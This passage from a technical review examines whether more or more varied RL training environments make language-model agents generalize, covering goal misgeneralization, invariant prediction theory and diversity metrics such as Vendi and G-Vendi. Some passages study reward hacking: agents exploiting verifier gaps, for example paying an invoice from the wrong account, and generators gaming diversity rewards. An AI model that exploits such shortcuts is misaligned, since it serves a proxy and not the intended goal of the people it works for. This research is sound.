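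*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. Its pipeline creates tasks by removing a working feature from an open-source program, which the agent must then rebuild. Increasing the number of filtered tasks from 1,000 to 3,000 to 5,545 improved scores at each step on two outside coding benchmarks and a held-out set of CodeMidas tasks. But the 3,000 filtered tasks produced better results than about 8,000 uncleaned, unfiltered ones. A large count can therefore be misleading if it includes bad tasks, but adding more good tasks still helped. As with other coding collections, these figures count tasks more than environments.

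*EnvSched* (2026), a proposal for scheduling training across many environments, argues that adding tasks, even well-chosen ones, can't make up for having too few environments. The studies by the Meta team and by Xi and colleagues can't test this, since they mostly compared environments one or two at a time. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train agents on small and large sets of environments at two levels of quality, with the same number of useful attempts in each run.

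## The case that held-out scores overstate generalization

People who want more environments and people who want better-chosen ones both cite scores on environments kept out of training. Skeptics think these scores overstate generalization, because test environments often share hidden regularities with the training environments. Their argument is partly a matter of logic, and the dispute is mostly over how often its assumptions hold.

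### Two agents with the same score

Suppose a generator produces hundreds of customer-service desks with different products, tools and policies, but makes every simulated customer honest. One agent takes the customer's word that an order has arrived, while another checks the delivery record first. Because the customers always tell the truth, both agents issue the same refunds and earn the same rewards. If the developer sets aside 50 of these desks for testing, those customers are honest too, so the agents get the same score.

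More generally, let $V_a(E)$ and $V_b(E)$ be the average returns of agents $a$ and $b$ in environment $E$. Suppose the agents earn the same return whenever some feature has its usual value. If the feature has that value in every training and test environment, then

$$V_a(E) = V_b(E) \quad \text{for every } E \text{ in training and testing}$$

Any average of these returns is also equal, so training does not favor the agent that checks, and the test cannot distinguish the two agents. Adding test environments makes the score more precise, but both agents still get the same score. A small penalty for long conversations would even make training favor the agent that skips the lookup.

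*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, the platform game in which agents ran past a moved coin, as a test of generalization. It reports that, with enough training levels, agents learned to play nearly optimally on all levels. But the coin was always in the same place, so the held-out levels couldn't reveal that agents would run past it if it were moved. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place. On 50,000 levels from a changed distribution, the agent got the coin only 59.13% of the time, and it may have run into some of those coins by accident.

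### What 200 environments can rule out

The number of environments does matter if the generator sometimes varies the feature. Say that an environment "breaks" a proxy behavior if the behavior fails to earn reward there. If each new environment independently breaks it with probability $p$, the chance that none of $n$ environments does is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.02$ and $n = 200$,

$$0.98^{200} \approx 0.018$$

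The chance that all 200 environments leave the proxy intact is only 1.8%, compared with 36% for 50 environments. The strongest argument for using many environments is that a developer can expose a proxy without knowing what it is.

But if the generator holds the feature constant, $p$ is zero and no environment breaks the proxy, whether there are 200 environments or 200,000.

A developer usually doesn't know which of these cases applies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a pipeline fixes the feature, and that otherwise each environment has the 2% chance of breaking the proxy. Then 200 environments from that pipeline have about a 49% chance of including at least one that breaks the proxy, and adding more environments can't raise this above 50%. Splitting the 200 environments evenly among four pipelines raises the chance to 78%, if each pipeline's chance of fixing the feature is independent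 of the others'. Independence matters because four teams that use the same language model to write customers might all get honest ones.

Even when the proxy fails in some test environments, the drop in the score may be too small to detect. If the proxy fails in 2% of environments, about four of 200 test environments are affected, and an agent that relies on it loses at most two percentage points on average. If the agent attempts one task in each environment and succeeds about 80% of the time, the standard error of its score is larger than that loss, at 2.8 points. The developer would have to look at the four environments separately, which requires knowing what sets them apart.

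### How often a proxy has to fail in training

An agent also has to fail often enough in training to stop following the proxy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that rare failures may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, only a share $\alpha$ of training levels can penalize the proxy, and training finds some agent whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, that agent may be one that always follows the proxy, because doing so lowers its average return by at most $\alpha$. If a share $\beta$ of deployment levels penalize the proxy by more than $C$ each, the agent then loses more than $\beta C$ on average. With $\alpha = 0.02$, $\varepsilon = 0.03$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$, an agent within 0.02 of the best average return in training would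 lose more than 0.45 in deployment.

They tested this with small agents in three grid worlds. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. Agents trained on randomly sampled levels kept heading for the corner unless about 10% of those levels had the cheese elsewhere. The share needed was also about 10% in the second grid world but only 1% in the third, so the 2% of altered levels that greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun is not a general threshold. In a similar maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

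It can help to favor training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In the cheese maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' methods for doing this worked when only 1% of the generated levels had the cheese away from its usual place. When the generator never moved the cheese, a method worked only if it could also edit levels to move it. This approach assumes that the reward is correct in levels where the proxy fails. If the verifier misses the same shortcut everywhere, the agent learns nothing from levels where the proxy fails.

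### What invariant prediction requires

Research on invariant prediction is more exact about what a given number of environments can achieve. Here, an environment is a dataset collected under one set of conditions, and the model predicts labels instead of acting. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that recognizes cows by the grass behind them. If 80% of the cows in one country's photos stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that the background is an unreliable guide. The paper's method, IRM, looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

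Two random subsets of one dataset are not diverse environments, because both follow the same distribution. Randomly splitting one generator's output into training and test environments has much the same weakness.

Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for linear models requires more than $d - r + d/r$ environments, where $d$ is the number of observed dimensions and $r$ is the number that the learned representation keeps. If the representation keeps 10 of 100 dimensions, that means more than 100 environments, none redundant given the others. They call this pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not extend the guarantee to nonlinear models.

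Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a simpler threshold for the number of training environments. In their model, some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while $d_e$ unreliable features can relate to it differently in each environment. With a linear model and unlimited data from each environment, IRM produces a predictor that ignores the unreliable features if there are more than $d_e$ environments that differ in the right way. With $d_e$ or fewer, it generally produces one that uses them, because that predictor has a lower training error. In a simulation with six unreliable features, IRM did no better than ordinary training when there were fewer than six environments, but much better when there were more than six.

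A constant feature defeats this guarantee at any number of environments. Let $\mu_e$ be the list of average values that the unreliable features take in environment $e$ for one of the two labels. The theorem requires that whenever $\mu_e$ is a weighted sum of the other environments' lists, $\mu_e = \sum_i \alpha_i \mu_i$, the weights do not add up to 1. Now suppose one feature has the same nonzero average $c$ in every environment. For that feature the equation becomes

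$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i c$$

so the weights must add up to 1, and the condition fails. Rosenfeld and colleagues treat such failures as negligible because they have probability zero when the averages come from a continuous random distribution. But a template that makes every customer honest isn't drawing at random, so the exception becomes the rule. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a similar result for a related model: if the averages of the misleading features are identical in all environments, no amount of data can identify the reliable ones.

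A different algorithm, from *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021), can work with far fewer environments. It filters out unreliable features in rounds and uses new environments in each round. The number of environments it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of unreliable features, so doubling those features adds a roughly fixed number of environments. The guarantee assumes that every environment varies the unreliable features at random. Even with that assumption, IRM and ordinary training can fail unless there are more environments than unreliable features.

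The results are less encouraging for nonlinear models, which are closer to language models. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can match the ideal predictor on nearly all its training data and still use unreliable features in environments sufficiently different from those in training. Avoiding this requires training environments that roughly cover the range of possible environments, and then ordinary training should work about as well.

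None of these theorems covers an agent that learns by trial and error, and nobody knows what $d_e$ would be for a language model, so the theorems don't establish that 200 or 2,000 environments are too few. They do support the skeptics on one point, that extra environments help only if they vary the features an agent might wrongly rely on.

### Five environments, two models

Xi and colleagues found that gains can be much smaller when training and test environments have less in common. They trained each 3-billion-parameter (3B) or 7-billion-parameter (7B) model in one of five environments, then tested it in all five. Different groups built the environments, but Xi and colleagues used the same reason-then-act format in all of them. The table gives the gains over the untrained model in percentage points.

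| Training environment | 3B, same environment | 3B, other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
| Average | +50.7 | +3.3 | +41.5 | +3.4 |

The smaller model's average gain was about 15 times as large in the training environment as in other environments, and the larger model's was about 12 times as large. Of the 40 scores in unseen environments, 28 rose and 12 fell. The later conference version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls this transfer "unstable" instead of "weaker", which fits the results better.

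SearchQA and WebShop both involve searching, so transfer between them can show the effect of shared structure. After training in SearchQA, the 7B model gained 18.5 points on WebShop, its largest gain in any unseen environment, and the 3B model gained 7.7 points. Training in WebShop raised each model's SearchQA score by only about 2 points. Similarity evidently helps, but more in one direction than the other, so a developer's estimate of transfer would depend heavily on which of the two environments it held out.

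Similarity between environments also doesn't explain all the results. The 3B model's biggest gain in an unseen environment was on WebShop after training in BabyAI, though the two have no apparent resemblance. Its score rose from 15.30 to 28.36, while the 7B model's score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after the same training. Dependence on BabyAI's lists of valid actions may explain the 7B model's drop, but it doesn't explain the 3B model's gain.

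The average change in score depended heavily on the test environment. For the 7B model, training on other environments raised the BabyAI score by an average of 10.6 points and lowered the ALFWorld score by an average of 1.4. Xi and colleagues point out that ALFWorld returns the same message, "Nothing happens", for every invalid action, so an agent gets little help in correcting itself.

The study also trained the 7B model in two environments, one after the other, for all 20 ordered pairs. The average gain in the three remaining environments was 3.8 points, barely more than the 3.4 points after training in one. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA gave the largest gain, 15.1 points, while training in ALFWorld and then WebShop gave a loss of 4.9 points. At this scale, the choice of second environment mattered far more than whether there was a second one, though this is weak evidence about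 the effect of going from 100 environments to 1,000.

These results show that a large gain in familiar environments doesn't reliably predict gains elsewhere. They don't show how much of the gap comes from constant features, because the five environments differ in many ways, including the knowledge, actions and feedback they involve.

### Replies to the skeptics

One reply is that a regularity does no harm if it also holds where people use the agent. If every order number identifies exactly one order, both in training and at real shops, an agent can safely rely on that. Even if one real customer in 1,000 lies, believing every customer lowers an agent's average reward by at most 0.001. Ignoring such regularities can also lower accuracy. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' simulation, the reliable features alone gave an accuracy of 71.9%, while the unreliable ones allowed 99.8% as long as their relation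 to the label held.

This reply works only if the developer knows which regularities will last. Some won't, because people react to the agent. Once customers discover that it believes them, more of them may lie. A gap in a verifier is also likely to be harmful in deployment, where customers care about the result and not about whether a program would have accepted it.

Another reply is that the argument shows only that two agents would score the same, not that training produces the worse one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the failure is possible but don't estimate how likely it is. When training doesn't determine which agent results, the outcome depends on what the model learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding cases where it had to pass through the line, it went for the gem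 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow color more than shape. That agent learned from scratch, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about dishonest customers and may check the record even if its reinforcement learning never required it to. It is unclear how much this helps, because reinforcement learning can also weaken existing habits. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, reinforcement learning often lowered scores outside the training environment.

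The best evidence against the skeptics comes from benchmarks that other groups built. Both *RLVE* and *Agent-World* reported higher average scores on such benchmarks after training. Quirks of a single pipeline can't easily explain these gains, so the strongest skeptical view, that agents learn only patterns specific to their environment generator, is wrong. The gains don't rule out the weaker view, because an agent can gain real skills and still pursue a proxy for the intended goal. The CoinRun agents, for example, avoided obstacles well but ran past the coin. An outside benchmark can also share the regularity that the agent relies on, for instance if its simulated customers are honest like those in training.

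### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as variety. A developer could answer most of the skeptics' argument by showing that its environments vary the features an agent might exploit, but it is unclear whether any existing diversity score measures this. If the number of environments is what matters, a random sample held out from a large suite is a reasonable test. Skeptics instead want tests on environments built by other developers, where they expect scores to drop. The size of the drop depends partly on whether agents have learned the task or only the format of the tool calls and observations. Training that reduces reward hacking in one set of environments may give an agent better goals, or it may only teach the agent which shortcuts those environments' verifiers catch.

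## Embedding scores: what semantic spread measures and misses

Reading 1,000 environments and judging how much they differ would take too long, so developers often compare the environments' texts with an embedding model. This is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The text can be a task description, the first message the agent receives, or the environment's source code.

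The usual way to compare two vectors $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two text embeddings is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. A customer-service desk for a pet shop would probably be close to one for a garden shop and further from one for an airline. But the calculation never runs the environment, so if two desks have different refund rules that appear only in their code, embedding their identical descriptions gives a distance of zero.

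### Averages, filters and plots

The simplest diversity score is the mean distance over all pairs of environments. Developers can also use the distances to remove near-duplicates. *Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, SemDeDup, on web text. SemDeDup sorts documents into thousands of clusters by their embeddings, compares documents within each cluster, and drops those that are closer to another than a threshold the developer sets. Lee and colleagues chose a threshold that removed half the data. With environments, a filter like this could delete a desk that differs from another only in its refund rule. It could also keep two desks that have identical rules but sell different products.

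A third use of embeddings is to plot them. t-SNE reduces the vectors to two dimensions while mostly keeping close neighbors together, so a varied set looks like a broad cloud and a repetitive one like a few tight clumps. The distances between clumps mean little. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) plotted 330 environments from each of two training runs, but called the plot illustrative and based its comparison on the Vendi score.

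### The Vendi score by hand

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2022, estimates how many distinct items a set effectively contains. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between $n$ items, with ones on the diagonal because each item is identical to itself. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

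where an eigenvalue of zero adds nothing to the sum. Each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction. With cosine similarity, the eigenvalues are never negative and always add up to 1. The quantity in the exponent is their entropy, which is highest when all the shares are equal.

If four environments are unrelated, $K$ has zeros everywhere off the diagonal and all four eigenvalues of $K/4$ are 0.25. The entropy is $\ln 4$, so the score is 4. If the four are instead two pairs of duplicates, with the pairs unrelated to each other, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The entropy is then $\ln 2$, so the score is 2.

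Now suppose every pair has a similarity of 0.5. Each row of $K$ adds up to $1 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2.5$, which gives one eigenvalue of $2.5/4 = 0.625$. The other three are each $(1 - 0.5)/4 = 0.125$. The score is then

$$\exp\big(-0.625 \ln 0.625 - 3 \times 0.125 \ln 0.125\big) \approx \exp(0.294 + 0.780) \approx 2.9$$

| Four environments | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1.00 | 4.0 |
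| Every pair half similar | 0.50 | 2.9 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| All identical | 0.00 | 1.0 |

The mean distance ranks the two identical pairs above the four half-similar environments, even though the pairs contain only two distinct environments. The Vendi score more sensibly ranks the half-similar environments higher. This makes it useful for checking generators, because a generator that keeps reusing a few templates produces clumps like the identical pairs.

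The score also depends on sample size. Dividing by the number of items doesn't fully correct for this, because a larger sample is more likely to contain close neighbors. The main run in *SPADE*, for example, gets about 0.88 per environment in batches of 24 but only 0.68 when Liu and colleagues score 100 environments at a time. Two developers' scores are therefore comparable only if they used the same sample size and embedding model.

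### How SPADE's environments scored

In SPADE, a single language model writes environments and trains in them. The environments in this experiment are text games, each a Python program with a hint attached. The model earns more reward for writing games that it wins about half the time and that the hint makes easier. Each writing prompt includes a document from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science texts, a practice Liu and colleagues call corpus grounding. The prompts also draw on a memory of earlier games.

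To calibrate the Vendi score, Liu and colleagues computed it for batches of 24 environments. Batches of identical environments scored 1.0, batches from a single subject area scored 14.8 to 16.5, and batches drawn from the whole run scored 21.3, the practical maximum. A batch on one subject would therefore reach at least two-thirds of that maximum, so most of the scale reflects how much the environments repeat each other, and only the top part shows whether they cover more than one subject. The main run stayed near the maximum, scoring 20.8 in the first 40 steps and 21.0 at the end.

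Without corpus grounding, the environments became nearly identical. The Vendi score began at about 1.6 per batch of 24, rose to about 5.2 around step 100 and then fell back to about 2. Late in the run, the model wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row, changing only the layout and minor details of the rules. A check for exact copies could have passed all 41, but the low Vendi score reflected the repetition. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with vectors based on word counts and found the same gap between runs with and without corpus grounding.

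The score is much less informative about how well the model learned. The next table compares each run's Vendi score per environment with its best checkpoint's average on eight outside benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and reasoning.

| Run | Vendi score per environment | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 0.68 | 58.3 |
| Without memory | 0.69 | 53.2 |
| Without memory or training of the writing role | 0.70 | 40.5 |
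| Without corpus grounding | 0.04 | 53.5 |
| Model before training | – | 50.2 |

The run with the highest diversity score had by far the worst result, almost 10 points below the untrained model. The run that collapsed into mazes did better than two of the three diverse runs. This comparison somewhat favors the collapsed run, because its best checkpoint came at step 111, near its peak in diversity, and its benchmark results stopped improving once the games became repetitive again. But even at that peak, a batch of 24 games contained only about five effectively distinct ones.

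Difficulty probably explains much of the pattern. Late in the full run, the model won between 20% and 80% of its attempts in about a third of the environments, which gave it both successes and failures to learn from. That share fell or collapsed in the runs with parts removed. A batch of 24 very different games that the model always loses would get a high Vendi score but teach the model nothing. The four runs can't show how much diversity contributes when difficulty is equal, since no two of them differ in diversity alone.

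Liu and colleagues also scored a fixed pool of environments written before training, and it got just 0.12. They left it out of their main comparison because a different process had produced it. They report that, at this model size, training on a fixed pool written by GPT-5.5 improved the benchmark average by 2.8 points, and training on one written by the base model improved it by 1.2 points. If the pool that scored 0.12 is one of these, it was better training material than the stream of new games that scored 0.70.

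A developer might respond by rewarding the generator directly for diversity. Liu and colleagues describe EvoEnv, which does this in part, by giving its generator a bonus for environments with novel embeddings. They also cite a 2026 finding by Ivison that generators learn to exploit explicit diversity rewards, and that supplying outside documents prevents collapse for longer. A generator could exploit such a reward just by changing the story around a fixed set of rules.

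### The interface that every game shares

All of SPADE's games have the same programming interface, whatever their subject. One function starts the game, and another takes an action and returns an observation and a reward. The agent puts every action inside `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command for drawing a box around an answer. The prompt template for the games always requires hidden information, several turns and partial rewards. An agent could learn habits that work only under these conventions, so it matters whether the Vendi score could reveal that all the games share them.

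The embedding almost certainly couldn't detect the interface that all the games share. The mean distance between games in the main run was 0.94, so the average similarity was only 0.06. If the embedding gave the interface much weight, the games would look considerably more alike. The word-count vectors are even less suited to detecting it, because their standard weighting gives the least weight to words that appear in every text. A distinctive term such as "entropy" or "volcano" counts for much more than the instructions for formatting an action.

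The scale has the same limitation, because Liu and colleagues' maximum of 21.3 comes from mixing games from the same run, which all use the shared interface. A score near that maximum means a batch is about as varied as SPADE's whole output. It doesn't measure how SPADE's output compares with environments that have other action formats, reward schemes or kinds of feedback.

Two experiments would test whether the score measures theme or structure. One is to rewrite half of a batch so that the agent acts through tool calls, without changing the stories. The other is to give a single maze 24 different stories while keeping the rules the same. If the score barely changed in the first experiment and rose sharply in the second, it would be measuring theme much more than structure.

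Environments with very different texts can also share verifier flaws. SPADE has a second set of environments for tool use, including a bank where a customer asks the agent to pay an invoice from a checking account. The verifier checks only that the agent paid the right invoice, so an agent that used the savings account would also pass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such details sometimes go unchecked. Environments set in a hospital or a telecom company could have the same gap, and an agent could learn to ignore this kind of instruction in all of them, even though their descriptions would be far apart in the embedding.

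### Do the scores predict generalization?

*Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports the main test of whether diversity scores predict performance on unfamiliar problems. The test covered mathematics and natural language inference, which asks whether one statement follows from another. A large language model generated a pool of 1.5 million examples for each task. The researchers drew about 300 training sets of varying diversity from the two pools and used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on each set.

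They then tested each model on seven outside benchmarks per task and divided its accuracy by that of a model trained on the whole pool. Differences in quality between sets were small because the same generator produced every example for a task. Comparing sets of equal size removed the effect of data volume.

The study also introduced a new score, G-Vendi. It uses the same formula as the Vendi score and changes only how it measures similarity. Instead of embedding an example's text, Jung and colleagues gave the example to a small language model and computed the gradient of its loss, which is the direction in which training on that example would move the model's weights. After scaling each gradient to length 1 and compressing it to 1,024 numbers, they computed

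$$K_{ij} = g_i \cdot g_j$$

where $g_i$ is the resulting vector for example $i$. The rest of the calculation is the same as for the four environments above.

G-Vendi uses gradients because the dot product of two examples' gradients roughly predicts how much a small training step on one reduces the loss on the other. Two word problems may be worded very differently, with different people and places, but need the same calculation, so training on one helps with the other. Their gradients would be similar, and G-Vendi would count them as nearly the same item, while an embedding model might place them far apart.

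The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the training sets matched the ranking of the resulting models on outside benchmarks. The values are Spearman correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The mathematics values are for sets of 100,000 examples.

| Diversity score | Mathematics | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Skill-set entropy | 0.81 | – |
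| Vendi score on text embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mean distance between text embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Variety of two-word sequences | 0.74 | 0.66 |

A language model lists the reasoning skills each problem needs, and skill-set entropy measures how varied the lists are. Skill-set entropy did better than text embeddings in mathematics, but Jung and colleagues didn't apply it to language inference.

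Text embeddings did fairly well in this test. A correlation of 0.75 or 0.84 is useful to a developer choosing between training sets, and in language inference the gap to G-Vendi was small. But every set for a given task came from one pool, with one generator and one format, so the results don't show whether a higher score identifies the better set when the sets come from different pipelines. In mathematics, the Vendi score on embeddings ranked the sets no better than the mean distance did, despite its advantage in the four-environment example.

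### Ten thousand personas, one hundred problems

Jung and colleagues also built a pair of training sets to separate varied reasoning from varied themes. They had a language model write math problems by imitating example problems and taking each setting from a persona, a short description of a person. DiverseReason used 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, while DiversePersona used 100 example problems and 10,000 personas.

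| Samples of 10,000 problems | DiverseReason | DiversePersona |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on outside benchmarks | 54.8 | 38.2 |
| G-Vendi | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Vendi score on text embeddings | 22.0 | 24.5 |

At the smaller size, the embedding score ranked DiversePersona higher, although models trained on it performed much worse. With 50,000 problems, the embedding scores were 30.8 for DiverseReason and 31.2 for DiversePersona, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The models' performance still differed by 21 points.

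This pair is an extreme case, built to separate the two kinds of variety. But the generators that Zhang and colleagues describe are similar. They keep the rules fixed and vary the products and stories, where DiversePersona varies the personas. A thousand environments with 20 sets of rules and 1,000 stories would resemble DiversePersona and would probably get a high embedding score.

In the study, models trained on 10,000 diverse examples often beat models trained on 100,000 less diverse ones on outside benchmarks. On test problems from the datasets that seeded the pool, volume mattered more and diversity less. These results are relevant to the dispute over the number of environments because they suggest that a developer who tests only on environments from its own pipeline may underestimate the value of variety and keep adding similar ones.

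### From fixed answers to agents

These experiments fine-tuned models on static problems with fixed answers, so each example had one gradient for a given model. In reinforcement learning, the agent writes its own attempts, so the same environment produces different gradients depending on what the agent tries, how the verifier scores it and how far training has gone. If every attempt fails, the reward provides no gradient. To apply G-Vendi to environments, a developer would have to choose which attempts to use and which model should generate them.

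The choice of model used to compute the gradients matters even for static problems. For sets of 10,000 math problems, the correlation between G-Vendi and performance was 0.90 with a small instruction-tuned model, but 0.77 with the base version of the same model. A small Llama model gave 0.91, so the score doesn't seem to depend on one model family.

Lee and colleagues tested G-Vendi on a different problem, choosing web documents for pretraining. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and averaged their results on ten benchmarks. DCLM and FineWeb are two large collections of web text.

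| Selection method | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Removing near-duplicates by embedding | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| Maximizing G-Vendi | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Maximizing G-Vendi and quality together | 54.0 | 46.5 |

Removing near-duplicates with SemDeDup didn't beat random selection on either collection, and it raised the G-Vendi score by only 7 points. Directly maximizing G-Vendi raised the average score of a training batch from 315 to 520, but improved the benchmark average by only about half a point. A large rise in a diversity score can improve the model only slightly, even when the score is a good predictor elsewhere. Quality filtering alone gave 53.0 on DCLM and 44.6 on FineWeb, and the largest gains came from combining it with diversity selection.

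Lee and colleagues found two further problems with embedding scores. On large collections, the score soon stopped rising when they tried to maximize it, so it could hardly distinguish one selection from another. It also favored short texts. Documents chosen to maximize it averaged 827 tokens, compared with 1,230 for a random sample. A developer who uses embedding scores to compare the source code of environments could likewise mistake shorter programs for more varied ones.

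Two other studies from 2026 come closer to agent training because they include reinforcement learning, though still on static problems. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter model solve the same math questions with many strategies, such as working backward or introducing an auxiliary quantity. They then fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions before reinforcement learning. These solutions had a Vendi score of 13.81, compared with 10.95 for solutions from a stronger model, and training on them led to better results than training on the stronger model's. This fits the idea that diversity helps, but it is only one comparison, and a model may also learn more easily from its own solutions than from another model's, whatever their diversity.

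Developers often estimate the value of a group of training examples by averaging the value of each example on its own, which can misjudge the group because examples can reinforce or cancel one another. Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, measured this error by also training on whole groups, then checked which diversity measures predicted it. The spread of the gradients within a group had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.63 with the error, while the Vendi score's correlation never exceeded 0.48. One of their two settings used reinforcement learning with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The result is another reason to prefer gradients to text for studying how examples interact in training, but it doesn't show that groups with more varied gradients generalize better.

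Text embeddings can sometimes replace measures that use a model's behavior. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, divided the questions in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks into groups to check how evenly models performed across the groups. Grouping the questions by the similarity of a model's predictions gave much the same results as grouping them by text embeddings from MiniLM, the family of embedding models used in *SPADE*. But unlike a multiple-choice question, which is little more than its text, an environment also has rules that may not appear in its description.

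In their survey of agent environments, Li and colleagues write that methods for checking whether environments work correctly are well established, but methods for measuring their diversity are under-researched. To repeat Jung and colleagues' experiment with agents, researchers would need to build many equal-sized sets of environments, train a separate agent on each set with reinforcement learning, and test the agents on environments from other pipelines. The sets would also have to be equally difficult. Otherwise, a result like SPADE's, where the most diverse run did worst, would be impossible to interpret.

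## Counting skills, domains and tools

A developer can measure a set's coverage by labeling each task with a category from a fixed list, then reporting how many categories contain tasks and how evenly the tasks fill them. For customer-service desks, the categories might be retail, airlines, telecom and banking. Coverage is easier to act on than an embedding score, because a developer whose set has no banking desks knows what to build next. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, the entropy of reasoning-skill labels also predicted results in mathematics better than text embeddings did.

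### The balance score

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, summarize evenness with a balance score. If a list has $N$ categories and $p_i$ is the share of tasks in category $i$, then

$$\text{Balance} = \frac{\exp(H)}{N}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i$$

The numerator is the effective number of categories. It equals the Vendi score of a set in which two tasks have a similarity of 1 if they share a label and 0 if they don't. Dividing it by $N$ gives a score that ranges from $1/N$, when all tasks are in one category, to 1, when every category has the same number of tasks.

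Suppose a developer has 70 retail desks and 10 each for airlines, telecom and banking. The entropy is

$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 3 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.94$$

so the effective number of categories is about 2.56 and the balance is $2.56/4 = 0.64$. With 25 desks in each category, it would be 1.

The developer can also raise the balance to 1 without building anything, by replacing "retail" with seven narrower categories, such as shoes and pet supplies, that each have 10 desks. The list then has ten equally full categories. Adding an empty category for hospitals to the original list instead lowers the balance to 0.51. Both changes alter the score while the desks stay the same, so balance scores are comparable only if they use the same list of categories.

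### TMax and its nine axes

Ivison and colleagues built TMax, the collection of terminal tasks that the RIVER recipe filters, by sampling from nine lists, which they call axes. The current release has 13,565 tasks.

| Axis | Number of values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 9 | Security |
| Skill type | 4–7 per domain | Algorithmic |
| Primitive skills | 20–40 per domain | Graph traversal |
| Persona | 6–18 per domain | Incident responder |
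| Programming language | 8 | Rust |
| Task complexity | 4 | 30 to 60 commands |
| Command complexity | 3 | Shell commands only |
| Type of input | 7 | Audio file |
| Type of verifier | 5 | Accuracy must reach a threshold |

For each task, a program draws values from these lists, including three to five primitive skills. Gemini 3 Pro then writes instructions, files and a verifier that match those values. The last five axes alone allow 3,360 combinations per domain, or about 30,000 across the nine domains, so the 13,565 tasks cover fewer than half of them.

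As with other coding collections, the team counts each task as an environment, although every task runs in a terminal and tasks in the same domain start from the same base image.

### Balance and results after equal training

To compare TMax with other collections, Ivison and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro assign each task to one of TMax's nine domains. They also trained Qwen3.5-9B on each collection with the same reinforcement learning recipe and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of hand-written terminal tasks. The next table includes the collections for which they report balance. The difficulty column shows how often Gemini 3 Flash solved a task on its first attempt, in samples of 250 tasks.

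| Training data | Tasks | Domain balance | Skill balance | Gemini 3 Flash success (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 13,565 | 0.997 | 0.738 | 49 | 29.6 ± 1.8 |
| Endless Terminals | 2,492 | 0.481 | 0.284 | 92 | 28.4 ± 1.6 |
| SWE-Smith | 59,136 | 0.146 | 0.042 | 54 | 27.3 ± 1.5 |
| CLI-Gym | 1,524 | 0.283 | 0.061 | 41 | 24.6 ± 1.6 |
| TermiGen | 3,556 | 0.646 | 0.477 | 57 | 21.2 ± 1.2 |
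| TerminalTraj | 5,138 | 0.363 | 0.374 | 54 | 15.9 ± 1.1 |
| No training | – | – | – | – | 20.5 ± 1.7 |

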